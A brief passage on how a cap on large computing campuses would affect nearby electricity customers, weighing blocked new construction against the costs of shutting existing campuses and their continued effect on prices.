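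Electricity customers near a large campus would gain the most from a cap that stopped the next campus before construction. They would also lose the most if an existing campus shut down without paying for the equipment built to serve it. A cap that let existing chips serve users would make such a shutdown unlikely, but it would also leave today's demand in place, along with much of its effect on prices.
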